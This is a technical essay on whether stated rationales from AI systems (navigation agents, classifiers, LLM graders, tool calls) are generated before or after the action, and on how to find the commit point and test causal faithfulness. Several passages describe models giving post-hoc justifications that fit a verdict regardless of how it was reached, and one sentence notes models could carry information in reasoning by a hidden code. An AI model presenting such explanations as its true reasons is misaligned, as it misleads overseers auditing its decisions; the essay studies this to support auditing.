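# Reasoning generated after the action it explains

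## What it means for a stated reason to come before or after an action

Many AI systems give reasons for their actions. A household robot outputs a sentence along with its next movement. A driving model describes the road before or after it gives a path. A classifier outputs a label with a justification, and a software agent that calls an outside tool fills in a field named "reason". Researchers call this text a rationale, and people use it to audit a system, trace its mistakes and decide how far to trust it. But many of these systems choose the action before they generate any of the rationale. The rationale may still be accurate, but it cannot have influenced the action.

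Suppose a robot finding its way out of a building reaches a junction with an exit sign. In one output format, it prints "the exit sign points left, so turn left". In another, it prints "turn left, because the exit sign points left". The robot goes left either way. Now suppose an engineer intercepts the clause about the sign as soon as it appears, changes it to "the exit sign points right", and lets the software continue. If the reason comes first, the software computes the turn with the altered clause among its inputs, so the robot may well go right. If the turn comes first, the software has already output it, so the edit changes only the explanation and the robot still goes left.

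*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a real version of this pair, built at the carmaker Li Auto. The model guides a car through an underground car park. In one sample output, the decision is to turn right and the reasoning cites a right-turn exit sign at an intersection. The training data present the same content in two orders, which the researchers call think-then-act (reasoning first) and decide-then-explain (decision first).

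### From tokens to an action

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. Each token has a vector of numbers, called its hidden state, which a stack of layers transforms. The model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the latest position.

Each layer does two things, in the account that Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, give. It mixes information across tokens, an operation known as self-attention, and then it transforms each token's vector separately. For the token at position t, the mixing step produces a weighted average

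o(t) = Σ a(t,i) · v(i), summed over positions i ≤ t,

where v(i), the "value", is the content that token i contributes and a(t,i) is its weight. The weight depends on a matching score between a "query" vector from token t and a "key" vector from token i.

The limit i ≤ t is the causal mask. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) included it in the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, so that the prediction at each position could depend only on outputs at earlier positions. The software sets the matching score of every later token to minus infinity. The weights come from exponentials of the scores, and the exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens get zero weight. Training cannot change this, because the mask is fixed rather than learned. Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones any other way inside the network, because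 self-attention is the only operation that makes one token's vector depend on another's, as Laus and colleagues point out.

Some Transformers do not use the mask. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a network may use the whole sequence at once for translation and sentiment classification, but not for text generation. Relying on the mask therefore requires first confirming that the given system uses it.

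Generating text this way would be slow if the model recomputed everything for each new token, so it stores the keys and values of all past tokens in a key-value cache. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) explains that these are simple linear functions of the hidden states. Each new token adds its own entries without altering the old ones. A rationale that follows an action can therefore draw on much of the intermediate computation that led to the action, and not just the printed word "left", because that computation is still in the cache, but the rationale cannot change it.

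Models can output actions in several ways. The simplest is to output the action as a token, such as the word "left" or a special code for a small movement of a robot arm. Many vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and instructions and output robot or vehicle actions, use a separate module instead, because a limited set of codes loses fine detail. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) found this loss in its own tests and concluded that no single kind of module suits every task.

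An action head is usually a small network that turns hidden states directly into numbers such as joint positions. An action expert is a larger network with its own layers, and it commonly refines random noise into a trajectory over several steps. *A1* (2026) offers either a head that reads the hidden states of extra tokens reserved for that purpose or an expert of about 400 million parameters, both on the same underlying model. *Decoupled Early Exits for Task-Dependent Compute Allocation in Flow-Matching VLAs* (2026) describes designs where each layer of the expert reads the keys and values of a corresponding layer in the main model.

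When a separate action head or action expert produces the action, the text may contain no action token, so the order of items on a screen is a poor guide to whether the rationale came before the action. That depends on which positions the module reads and whether they come before or after the rationale.

### Two ways to generate the same pair

Write x for everything the model receives (images, instructions, history), r for the rationale and d for the decision. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting up the chance of getting a particular r and d together. Think-then-act follows

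p(r, d | x) = p(r | x) · p(d | r, x).

The model draws a rationale from the input, and then draws a decision that may depend on both the input and that rationale. Decide-then-explain follows

p(r, d | x) = p(d | x) · p(r | d, x).

Here the decision depends on the input alone, and the rationale may depend on the input and the decision.

The left-hand sides are identical because both formulas describe the same pair of outputs, and each pair can be as frequent under one procedure as under the other. For example, if the exit sign is half hidden, the robot might output "points left" with a left turn in 80% of runs and "points right" with a right turn in the other 20%. Either order of generation can yield exactly those figures, so someone with a two-column log of reasons and actions from ten thousand finished runs could not tell which order the software had used.

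The difference appears when the engineer overwrites the rationale with "points right" in every run. Under think-then-act, the probability of each decision becomes p(d | r′, x), where r′ is the engineer's text, and in this example the robot always turns right. Under decide-then-explain, the probability stays at p(d | x), and the robot still turns left in 80% of runs. The formulas differ in whether the rationale can influence the decision or the decision can influence the rationale, which ordinary logs do not record.

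Real models don't fit this account exactly, because a model that learns to give the reason first seldom ends up with the same probabilities as one that learns to give the action first. Lin and colleagues warn that their two versions differ in training as well as in output order, because the order changes which inputs the decision's training signal depends on.

### Causally upstream

A rationale is causally upstream of an action if changing the rationale, with all else held fixed, can change the action.

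"All else" means the input, the model's weights and, if the model samples its tokens instead of always taking the most likely one, the random draws. A tester who cannot fix the draws has to compare frequencies over many runs. The definition applies to one particular action, so a sentence that comes too late to affect the action in this turn may still be part of the input for the next.

It is easier to show that a rationale is upstream of an action than to show that it isn't, because a single edit to the rationale that changes the action is enough. An edit that doesn't change the action shows much less, since a different edit might have changed it. Ruling out every edit requires an argument from the structure of the system, such as the causal mask together with proof that the action came first.

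Lin and colleagues tested whether their think-then-act model's decisions depended on its reasoning. They replaced the reasoning with a fixed passage that did not fit the scene, and left the image and the weights unchanged. Navigation F1, a combined measure of wrong and missed decisions, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%, so the reasoning text did influence the decisions.

Readers often infer that a stated reason led to an action from weaker evidence, most commonly that the text agrees with the action. But the explanation also agrees with the action when the robot turns first and explains afterwards, because a model with reasonable language skills that has just printed "turn left" will follow it with a case for turning left. The same confusion arises over citations. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), which covers systems that retrieve documents and cite them in their answers,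 distinguishes a citation's correctness from its faithfulness, and makes a causal relation between the cited text and the answer a basic condition of faithfulness.

A stated reason can accurately predict an action even if it was written afterwards, so accurate prediction doesn't show that the reason led to the action. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected explanations for a large set of sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Annotators saw the sentences and the label, and wrote down why the label was right. A network that received only the explanation then recovered the label in 96.83% of test cases. The explanations predicted the labels so well because annotators had written them to justify those labels. Rewording an explanation could not have changed its label, which was already fixed. Similarly,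 if a robot's rationales predict its turns with 97% accuracy, they may have been written to fit turns it had already chosen.

A rationale can be upstream of an action without being its only cause. The term p(d | r, x) still contains x, so the model may base part of its decision directly on the image. Lin and colleagues say their result does not establish that the text is the sole source of the decision. Making the text the only direct cause requires a special design, such as the one Camburu and colleagues built. One network wrote an explanation from the sentence pair, and a separate network chose the label from that explanation without access to the pair. Accuracy fell from 83.96% to between 81.59% and 81.71%.

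An ExplainThenPredict model writes its explanation before choosing a label, while a PredictAndExplain model chooses the label first and passes it as a word to the part that writes the explanation. Later papers use the terms explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain for output orders in general. Explain-then-predict therefore now includes ordinary chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons in text before it answers and keeps the question in view throughout. In this looser sense, the two terms correspond to think-then-act and decide-then-explain. The older pair is common in work on classifiers, and the newer pair comes from work on robots and cars.

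### Two kinds of faithfulness

"Faithful", the usual word of praise for a rationale, has covered two different properties. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them. Explanatory faithfulness means that the explanation reflects how the model reached its decision, while causal faithfulness means that the decision depends on the generated reasoning. The 2024 paper presents causal faithfulness as a requirement in addition to explanatory faithfulness. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as separate questions, which is more convenient because a system can have either property without the other.

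By definition, only reasoning that comes before the answer can be causally faithful, because a decision cannot depend on text that did not exist when the model computed it. Reasoning that comes afterwards can still be explanatorily faithful. If a robot turned left because of an exit sign, "because the exit sign points left" is a true account of the turn, no matter when the robot produced it. Researchers can test for this by changing the input and checking whether the explanation changes accordingly.

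Stating a reason before an action makes causal faithfulness possible but does not guarantee it. Siegel and colleagues note that in earlier experiments chain-of-thought had improved accuracy only slightly outside mathematics-focused tasks, and that stronger models may be able to solve more and more tasks without writing anything out. Such a model can write its reasoning first and make little use of it. Even when the action does depend on the written reasoning, a human reader might learn nothing true from it, because the model might use words in a sense that has drifted from the human one or carry information in them by a hidden code.

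The question "is this explanation faithful?" divides into several questions, and answering them in order saves work. For example, deletion experiments are unnecessary if no later computation reads the text.

1. Find the commit point, the last computation that can still change the action the system carries out, and see whether the rationale exists by then.
2. Look for any other route from the text to the action, for example a retry or a later step that takes the text as input.
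3. Where a route exists, delete, blank or replace the rationale and measure whether the action changes. This is text ablation.
4. Separate what the reasoning text did to the model in training from what it does at run time.
5. Where the rationale comes first, check for pre-commitment, the case in which the model's internal state already settles the action.
6. Test whether the explanation is accurate, which remains worth knowing even when the text had no influence at all.

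## Finding the point at which the action is fixed, with a navigation agent as the example

The commit point is the last computation that can still change the action. An engineer with the code, or a detailed enough description of the system, can find it in four steps.

1. Name what the system executes.
2. Find the token or vector from which the software reads that action.
3. List the positions to which that token or vector may attend, meaning the positions whose contents can enter its computation.
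4. Check whether anything that runs later can revise the action before the system carries it out.

If the rationale is not on the list in step 3, and no later process in step 4 takes it as input, it did not influence that action.

Step 1 is harder than it looks because the output that a model labels "action" may only be an instruction to another program. *Grounding VLN* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot navigator of this kind. Its model writes out its reasoning and then outputs a command to move, turn or stop. With a move command, it also marks a target pixel in the camera image. A separate planner converts the pixel to a position in the room, searches a map for an obstacle-free path and drives the robot along it. The planner therefore makes the final choice of the small turns and forward steps that the robot executes.

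### Order on the page and order of computation

The layout of an output can't replace these steps, because an interface can print the reasoning above the action even if the software computed the action first, and a developer can swap the two without changing the model. Timestamps aren't much more reliable. The software may compute the vector that determines an action several seconds after the rationale appears, but if that vector sits at an earlier position than the rationale, the causal mask still prevents the rationale from affecting it.

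A paper's own account of its system can mislead in the same way, as the navigation agent EvolveNav shows.

### How EvolveNav chooses a move

*EvolveNav* (Lin, Nie and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to follow written directions through a building. (Chai, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the same name for a different system, which finds objects.) The agent moves between fixed viewpoints in a simulator. At each viewpoint it receives the directions, a panorama of its surroundings and a record of its route so far, and it either picks a neighbouring viewpoint or stops. A run succeeds if the agent stops within three metres of the target.

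The researchers built EvolveNav by adapting NaviLLM, an agent that outputs its moves without any reasoning (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Learning a Generalist Model for Embodied Navigation*). Both agents combine an image encoder with Vicuna-7B, an open language model. EvolveNav's prompt contains the directions, numerical features for the past route and the candidate views, and then two headings. The first heading, "Action Decision", is followed by a special token named cls. The prompt ends with the second heading, "Navigational Reasoning", and the model then writes its rationale, for example, that the agent should head for a view with a door and a hallway to its left.

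Two equations in the paper describe what happens next. In slightly simplified notation they are

(f, r) = F_LLM(P)

a = F_action(f),

where P is the prompt, f is the hidden state of the cls token, r is the reasoning text and a is the move. F_LLM is the language model and F_action is the action head. Lin, Nie and colleagues write that the second computation takes place "under the guidance of CoT reasoning", where CoT stands for chain-of-thought. But r is not among the inputs to the action head.

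The agent either moves to a neighbouring viewpoint or stops. The software reads this action from f through the action head and always takes the highest-ranked option. Under a causal mask, the cls token can attend to the directions, the route features, the candidate views, the words "Action Decision" and itself. The paper describes no verifier, retry or safety filter between the action head and the simulator, so the commit point is the choice of the top-ranked option.

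It might still seem that the reasoning could reach cls indirectly, through some other token that reads the text and passes its content on. The mask rules this out as well. Suppose cls is at position c, and write h(l, t) for the hidden state at position t after l layers. Then

h(l+1, c) = G(h(l, 1), …, h(l, c)),

where G stands for everything the next layer does. Every hidden state on the right belongs to a position at or before c. The same formula holds for each of those positions, so each of them depends only on positions at or before its own. Following this down through the layers to the input shows that f is a function of the first c tokens alone. The reasoning starts after position c, so f is the same whatever the model goes on to write.

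The rationale is also less of a report on the decision than its position after the action suggests. In the first equation, r depends on the prompt and not on a, because the software does not write the chosen viewpoint into the sequence before the reasoning begins. The second factor in the decide-then-explain notation is therefore p(r | x) rather than p(r | d, x). The text and the move will often agree, since the text can draw on the cached keys and values of the cls token. But the action head and the text generator each produce their own answer from the same prompt, so if two viewpoints are almost tied, the head may pick one while the text recommends the other.

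### What the conclusion depends on

This argument assumes a causal mask, but the paper doesn't specify the mask or when the software reads the cls feature. The abstract of the 2026 journal version by Lin, Nie and colleagues describes the same two training stages and tests on additional sets of routes, but it doesn't mention either detail. The guide to the public NaviLLM code from Zheng and colleagues doesn't mention them either. This leaves four possible combinations of mask and reading time.

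| | Software reads cls before generating the text | Software reads cls after generating the text |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal mask** | Text cannot affect the move | Text cannot affect the move |
| **No causal mask** | Text cannot affect the move | Text could affect the move |

The mask makes no difference in the left-hand column, because the software reads cls before the text exists. In the top right-hand cell, the text exists but the mask blocks it. The text can influence the action only if the system drops the mask and waits for the text before reading cls.

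That combination is unlikely. Vicuna normally uses a causal mask, and EvolveNav's training gives another reason to think the researchers kept it. During training, the model learns to predict each word of a prepared rationale from the prompt and the preceding words, while the whole rationale is already in the sequence. If cls could attend forward, its hidden state would contain information about the entire rationale, and later reasoning tokens could attend to cls to get the words they were supposed to predict. The model would learn to copy from cls, which wouldn't work at run time because the rationale wouldn't have been written yet. The published examples show the model writing sensible rationales for new scenes, which would be surprising if it had been trained this way.

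This evidence is indirect. The stated reasoning could have influenced the move at that step only if the EvolveNav code both removes the causal mask and reads cls after generating the text.

### Replacing the continuation

Anyone who can run the model can test this with little compute. The tester repeats a single navigation step with the same weights, prompt and random seed. In one run the model generates its reasoning as usual, in another the tester stops it before the first word, and in others the tester inserts replacement text after the prompt, such as part of a recipe or an argument for a different viewpoint. In each run the tester records the probabilities that the action head assigns to all the options at the moment when the software would normally read them. In the run without text, that moment comes straight after the prompt. If the text cannot affect the action, the probabilities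 are identical in every run.

Testers should record the whole distribution, not just the top move, because a replacement might shift the probabilities without changing which option comes first. With random sampling, the move can also change when the probabilities haven't. Generating a sentence can use up random numbers, so deleting it may change a later draw. EvolveNav avoids this by always taking the top option, but Zheng and colleagues sampled NaviLLM's moves on two of their benchmarks, at a very low temperature (a setting that strongly favors the top option).

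"Identical" also needs a tolerance, because computers round the result of each addition, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On a graphics processor, that order may depend on the length of the sequence and the batch size, which is the number of prompts processed together. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities depending on what else is in its batch. Lin, Nie and colleagues evaluated EvolveNav with a batch size of two, so a tester who reuses their settings may well see such differences.

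Running one prompt at a time removes much of this noise. Using replacement texts with equal numbers of tokens removes more, because the inputs then have the same shape in every run. Repeating an unaltered run in several different batches shows how large the remaining noise is. A difference of that size is not evidence of influence, even if it changes which of two nearly tied viewpoints the agent chooses. A larger difference that varies with the wording of the replacement means that the text influences the action and that the code differs from the assumed design.

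A few replacements are enough because the argument from the mask covers every possible text, and the experiment only has to show that the code meets the argument's assumptions.

### What the ablations measure

Lin, Nie and colleagues support their approach with ablations, experiments that add or remove parts of a method and compare the results. They tested the agent on R2R, a standard set of routes through 90 scanned indoor environments, in environments it had not seen in training. In the first comparison, the agent learned by copying expert routes, which is called imitation learning. The baseline succeeded in 46.90% of runs. Training on prepared rationales raised this to 49.62%, and the full method reached 51.15%.

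It would be easy to read these figures as evidence that the reasoning guides the moves. But each figure comes from a separately trained model. In the first training stage, the researchers minimised

L = L_action + λ · L_reasoning,

where the first term penalises wrong moves, the second penalises departures from the prepared rationale, and λ was 1. (They applied the second term with a probability of 0.5, to avoid overfitting.) Both terms adjust the weights of the same language model, including the weights that compute f. A model that has learned to name the landmarks in the correct view may well be better at choosing that view, whether or not it writes anything at run time.

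The ablations therefore measure the effect of training on reasoning. *Aux-Think* studies this effect more directly by comparing navigators that reason before acting, after acting or not at all. None of the ablations keeps the trained weights but removes the reasoning text at run time. If EvolveNav's mask is causal, such a variant would score the same as the full model.

A second comparison varied the kind of rationale used in training. Here the agent also practised from places it had reached through its own choices, which raised all the scores.

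| Reasoning labels used in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 70.11% |
| Free-form reasoning | 69.39% |
| Direction only | 67.05% |
| Landmark only | 68.32% |
| Direction, with a landmark taken from the instructions | 69.77% |
| Direction, with landmarks taken from the image (EvolveNav's formalised labels) | 71.26% |

Training on reasoning did not help in general, since four of the five kinds of label left the success rate below the baseline. The fifth raised it by 1.15 percentage points, a small margin for a test of this size. *VISTA* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this part of R2R has 783 routes with three sets of directions each, which makes about 2,350 runs. Each success rate therefore has a standard error of about one point from chance alone, and random variation between training runs adds to that. The full method's gain of 4.25 points under imitation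 learning is harder to attribute to chance.

In the same experiment, free-form reasoning took about 7.8 seconds per step and the formalised version about 2.5 seconds. Lin, Nie and colleagues present this as an important reduction for an agent that has to make many decisions in a row. Under a causal mask, the agent need not wait for the text at all, because the software could read the move from cls and start moving straight away. A developer who wanted the rationale for the log could generate it during the move.

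### How the action selects the text

In EvolveNav's training, the correct action determines what the rationale should be. To prepare the first set of rationales, the researchers ran an image-captioning model on the view that the correct move leads to. They used a language tool to extract landmarks from the caption, took the direction from the view's heading, and combined the two in a sentence template. Each of these rationales therefore describes the right answer, much like the explanations that Camburu and colleagues collected from annotators who already knew the label.

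The second training stage adds the model's own text, which the researchers call self-enriched labels. The rule is

label = R if a = a*, and otherwise the prepared rationale,

where R is the text that the model generated, a is the move it chose and a* is the correct move. If the move was right, the text becomes a training label. The researchers describe the selected texts as correct reasoning, but the rule checks only the move. Suppose the agent rightly goes left while its text recommends a hallway on the right. That text passes the filter, and the model then trains on it.

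The other branch of the rule matters more when investigating an accident. When the agent chooses wrongly, the training label describes the correct move instead of the chosen one. The model is therefore never trained to describe its own mistakes, and after a wrong turn its text may describe where the agent should have gone. A mismatch between the text and the move could still be a useful warning sign, but the text would be a poor guide to what caused the error.

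The paper's illustrated examples don't settle this either. In one, the agent has to leave a bedroom. EvolveNav mentions a door and a hallway and picks the exit, while NaviLLM picks a view that keeps it in the room. But EvolveNav's text could fit its move just as well if it came from a branch of the computation that had no effect on the move.

### Navigators that write first

Several other navigation agents generate the reasoning before the action. *NavCoT*, an earlier system, prompts the model to imagine the next view, select the candidate that best matches it, and then determine the action from those steps. *VISOR* (2026) outputs detailed reasoning, then a short summary, then a waypoint. In their review of earlier work, Li, Han and colleagues discuss EvolveNav alongside NavCoT as a chain-of-thought navigator. The label accurately describes how both were trained, but the two agents arrive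 at a move differently.

VISTA is less clear-cut. Huang and colleagues describe their agent's reasoning as part of the control loop, not as after-the-fact explanation. The agent works out what it is looking for, checks whether that goal is in view, and then selects the best action and justifies it. The first two stages come before the action is selected, but the justification may come after. An auditor would need to see the raw output to know which sentences could have influenced the action.

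DV-VLN (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which is built on the language model LLaMA-2, shows how the four steps turn out for a text-first agent. The software turns each candidate view into a short description labelled with a letter. The model then writes the landmark it predicts next, the letter of the view that matches, and the letter of its action. In one example, it predicts a bathroom door, matches it to option C and outputs C as the action.

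The agent executes one of the lettered options. At each step, the software samples several outputs and reads a proposed option from the letter in each output's action field. Under LLaMA-2's causal mask, that letter can attend to the prompt and to the two items before it, so the rationale can influence the proposal. Step 4 matters here, unlike for EvolveNav, because a proposal is not yet a move. If all the samples agree, the agent executes their shared choice. If they disagree, the model judges whether each candidate is the correct next step. The software also hides a landmark in the directions and asks the model to recover it on the assumption that the agent takes that candidate. The software adds up the "true" verdicts and correct recoveries for each candidate, and the agent executes the one with the highest total.

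The commit point therefore varies between steps: the action is fixed at the agreement check when the samples are unanimous, and at the comparison of totals when they are not. In a test on 90 routes, a simple majority vote among the samples gave a success rate of 40%, and the two kinds of question together raised it to 52%. The later stage evidently overturns enough proposals to affect the success rate, so an auditor who treated the first action letter as the commit point would sometimes explain a move that the agent never made.

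In every DV-VLN training label, the matching view and the correct action are the same option, so the model may have learned to copy the letter from one field to the next. Editing the matching letter could then change the action even if the expected landmark, the part of the rationale that reads most like a reason, has little influence. To test the landmark's influence, a tester would have to alter it and let the model choose the matching view again.

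## Checking the order in classifiers, automated graders and tool calls

EvolveNav computes its move from a hidden state, so an auditor has to establish which positions can influence that state. Most classifiers, automated graders and tool-calling agents are easier to check because the software reads the decision from the model's output text. Once the model has written "fake" or a score of 4, later text cannot change it, whatever attention mask the model uses.

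Finding out what the model wrote first takes work because some models don't follow the order a developer requested, software may rearrange the fields before they reach a log, and current models often write hidden reasoning before any visible output.

### Classifiers that give the label first

In the early designs, one network chose the label and another wrote the explanation. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that names the species of a bird in a photograph and then justifies the name, for example by citing a western grebe's long white neck and red eye. An image classifier predicts the species without ever receiving the explanation, which a language network writes from the image features and the predicted species.

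The researchers wanted the label to shape the text. If the language network mistakes a red eye for a red eyebrow, knowing the species can correct the wording. But when the predicted species is wrong, the label may lead the network to describe features that the bird in the photograph doesn't have. Hendricks and colleagues called their sentences justifications, which show how the visible evidence fits an output. They distinguished these from introspection, which describes how the model reached the output. In the lecture slides *CS388*, Durrett adds that a network trained on human sentences will probably produce explanations that look good, whether or not the classifier used the features they mention.

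The PredictAndExplain network that Camburu and colleagues built for sentence pairs has the same layout. Its explanation generator received the correct label during training but the classifier's predicted label at run time, so it also justified wrong labels. Among the first 100 test pairs, the researchers counted only those the network had labelled correctly and found 34.68% of the explanations correct. Their two explain-first models reached 49.8% and 64.27%. Order is only part of the reason for this gap, because the researchers had tuned PredictAndExplain for label accuracy and the other two for text quality.

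In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) replaced the separate classifier with one model that wrote the label and then the explanation as a single string, such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible" for a film review. They requested an explanation by putting the word "explain" in front of the input. The model reads that word before it chooses the label, so the request could change the label even though the explanation itself could not. The researchers judged the explanations by asking crowd workers whether each one supported the predicted label, so a persuasive explanation would pass however the model had arrived at the label.

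### Explanation first against label first

In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) compared the two orders on four language models without retraining them. They put worked examples in the prompt, with the explanation either before or after the answer, and the model continued in the same format. They tested the models on invented puzzles ("Who hangs out with a student?"), questions about encyclopedia paragraphs with misleading paragraphs mixed in (HotpotQA), and sentence pairs from e-SNLI.

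Ye and Durrett used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, so explanations generated after the labels could not influence them. Beam search, by contrast, extends several candidate outputs in parallel and keeps the one with the highest total probability, so it could select a label because a likely explanation followed it.

Each cell in the table gives the percentage when the explanation came first, followed by the percentage when the label came first. "Factual" means that the explanation was true to the puzzle, and "consistent" means that the answer followed from the explanation.

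| Model | Accuracy, puzzles | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Accuracy, e-SNLI | Factual, puzzles | Consistent, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 29.6 / 40.2 | 52.6 / 43.3 | 39.3 / 43.4 | 77.2 / 64.0 | 47.2 / 81.2 |
| GPT-3 | 47.1 / 51.3 | 54.1 / 48.7 | 40.4 / 48.7 | 59.2 / 52.4 | 64.8 / 83.2 |
| InstructGPT | 58.5 / 53.6 | 58.2 / 51.5 | 41.8 / 59.4 | 72.8 / 51.6 | 64.8 / 95.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | 86.9 / 81.1 | 82.4 / 77.2 | 75.6 / 69.4 | 91.6 / 83.2 | 85.2 / 96.4 |

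Only text-davinci-002, the strongest of the four, did better with the explanation first on every task. It solved 72.0% of the puzzles without any explanations in the prompt and 81.1% with the label-first format. Because it wrote its own explanations after answering, the nine-point gain must come from the worked examples. An accuracy gain from adding explanations is therefore weak evidence that the model's own explanations improve its answers.

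On the puzzles, all four models' explanations were more often consistent with the answer, but less often factual, when the answer came first. We would expect this if a model that has just written "Mary" then asserts whatever would make "Mary" correct. On HotpotQA, however, InstructGPT's explanations were more consistent when they came before the answer (91.2% against 82.0%).

The false explanations still helped show whether an answer was correct. When InstructGPT answered the puzzles before explaining, its explanation and answer were either both right or both wrong in 89.6% of cases, compared with 66.5% when it explained first. Explanations written after the answer were therefore a better guide to whether it was correct, even though they had no influence on it.

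Some of this has changed with later models. In *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 62 models with the explanation placed before the prediction and after it. They inserted words into the input and checked whether the explanations mentioned the words that changed the prediction. Larger models consistently scored better. According to Durrett's slides, developers also now train models to reason step by step without being prompted, so a modern "label-first" classifier may have reasoned before it printed the label.

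### Auditing a fake-image detector

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs. Eight of the detectors were general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6-sol, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Kimi-K3. The researchers sent each model one image and asked for a reply in JSON, a text format with named fields. They listed the "verdict" field first, to be filled with "real" or "fake", and then the "reason" field, usually 60 to 120 words. The detection prompt in *SynCred-Bench* (2026) also lists the judgment first.

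For the four-step procedure, the action is the classification that counts towards the benchmark score, which the software reads from the verdict. If the model follows the listed order, it chooses the verdict from the image, the prompt and the opening of the JSON object, before writing any of the reason. The verdict can change later only if the model generates the response again, which presumably happened whenever a response hit the output limit, initially 4,096 tokens, and the software doubled it. A reason of 120 words would not get near that limit, but long hidden reasoning might.

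Yu and colleagues turned hidden reasoning off, or requested none, for the two Qwen models, DeepSeek, MiniMax and GPT, but requested a low level for GLM, Kimi and Gemini. All eight models printed the explanation after the verdict, so it couldn't have affected the verdict. In GLM, Kimi and Gemini, however, it may repeat hidden reasoning that came before the verdict. The verdicts and explanations that the researchers kept can't show on their own whether it does.

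One of their examples suggests how much a model's stated reasons can change to fit its verdict. When a picture of a tiger incident appeared inside the original social-media post, Gemini called it fake and cited visual anomalies. After the researchers cropped away the surrounding text, leaving the tiger unchanged, Gemini called the picture real and cited its coherent animal detail, clothing and lighting.

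Other reasons held up better. GPT called a picture of a train fake and cited the watermark of the video generator Sora, then accepted the picture after a crop removed the watermark. Across 37 images where cropping removed a watermark or other disclosure of AI generation, the eight models together lost 91 correct detections and gained 2. Across 35 images where the crop removed neither a disclosure nor text about the claim, they lost 18 and gained 21. A reason that mentions the watermark may well be accurate, even though the model gave it after the verdict.

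Specialised detectors can also give the verdict before the explanation. In *Spot the Fake*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on answers that open with the verdict and then describe flaws in the image. It reached 84.3% accuracy on an outside test set, against 81.6% for a version with an ordinary classification layer. Because the verdict comes first, any benefit from the explanations must have come through training. Other models wrote the training descriptions after being told whether each image was real, so those descriptions were also justifications.

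### Graders that score before or after giving reasons

Developers often use one language model to grade another's output, and the grade can depend on whether the grader gives its score or its reasons first. In *BoRP*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this at Alibaba by comparing their graders' ratings, from 1 to 5, with those of human experts on 700 conversations. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

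| Grader | Reason, then score | Score, then reason | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.245 | 0.564 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.690 | 0.733 | 0.697 |

Agreement was lowest for all three graders when they gave the reason first. Qwen3-Max reached 0.733 when it gave the score first and then the reason, which Sun and colleagues take as confirmation that stronger models benefit from "explicit reasoning steps". But the printed reason came after the score, so it cannot have improved it. The prompt could have, because it told the grader to formulate a one-sentence rationale and base the score on it before printing the score. Hidden reasoning could also have helped, if it was switched on. The lead over the score-only format is small, at 0.036, given that Qwen3-Max's results varied by about 0.02 between subsets of the data.

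Qwen2.5-14B's drop to 0.245 is partly due to a change in the level or spread of its scores. Its ordinary correlation with the experts, which such changes don't affect, fell much less, from 0.582 in the score-only format to 0.476. *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) reports a similar shift in an older model, GPT-4, which gave dialogues a mean score of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first. A team that swaps the two fields halfway through a project could mistake this shift for a change in the system it is grading.

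Evidence on which order gives better grades is mixed. In *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024), graders that wrote an analysis first did better on 85% of the measures, while the scores of rating-first graders did not always match the reasons that followed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that removing the explanation judges wrote before their verdicts generally made results worse on the easier of two question sets. On the harder set, weaker models often did much worse without it, but a few of the strongest did about as well or slightly better. Sun and colleagues allowed only one sentence of reasoning, which may be why it helped so little in their tests. A grader therefore needs testing in the format it will use.

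Some evaluation software reads a judge model's verdict from the probabilities of its first token instead of from its text. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) studied judges that choose the better of two responses. Three Qwen3 judges did not open with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. The researchers took 924 such pairs and read a verdict from the first token anyway. When they swapped the order of the two responses, 89.7% of these verdicts flipped, so the judge mostly favoured a position. When they let the judge finish writing before reading the verdict, 47.5% flipped.

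A judge that opens with one letter may still reason its way to the other. This happened on up to 5.5% of pairs, depending on the judge. The commit point then depends on which letter the grading software takes. The reasoning can influence the grade if the software takes the final letter, but not if it takes the opening one.

### Field order in structured output

Developers often specify named fields so that a program can read the model's output. The model still generates the output from left to right, so if "answer" comes before "reasoning_steps", it generates the reasoning after the answer, despite the field's name. The judge prompt in *The Silent Judge* (2025) lists "selected_response" before "reason", so a judge that follows this order chooses a response before explaining the choice.

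Asking a model to reason first doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave models a task that involves joining the last letters of several words, and wanted the reasoning before the answer. In JSON mode, which ensures valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo put "answer" before "reason" in every response, so it was answering directly even though it appeared to show its working.

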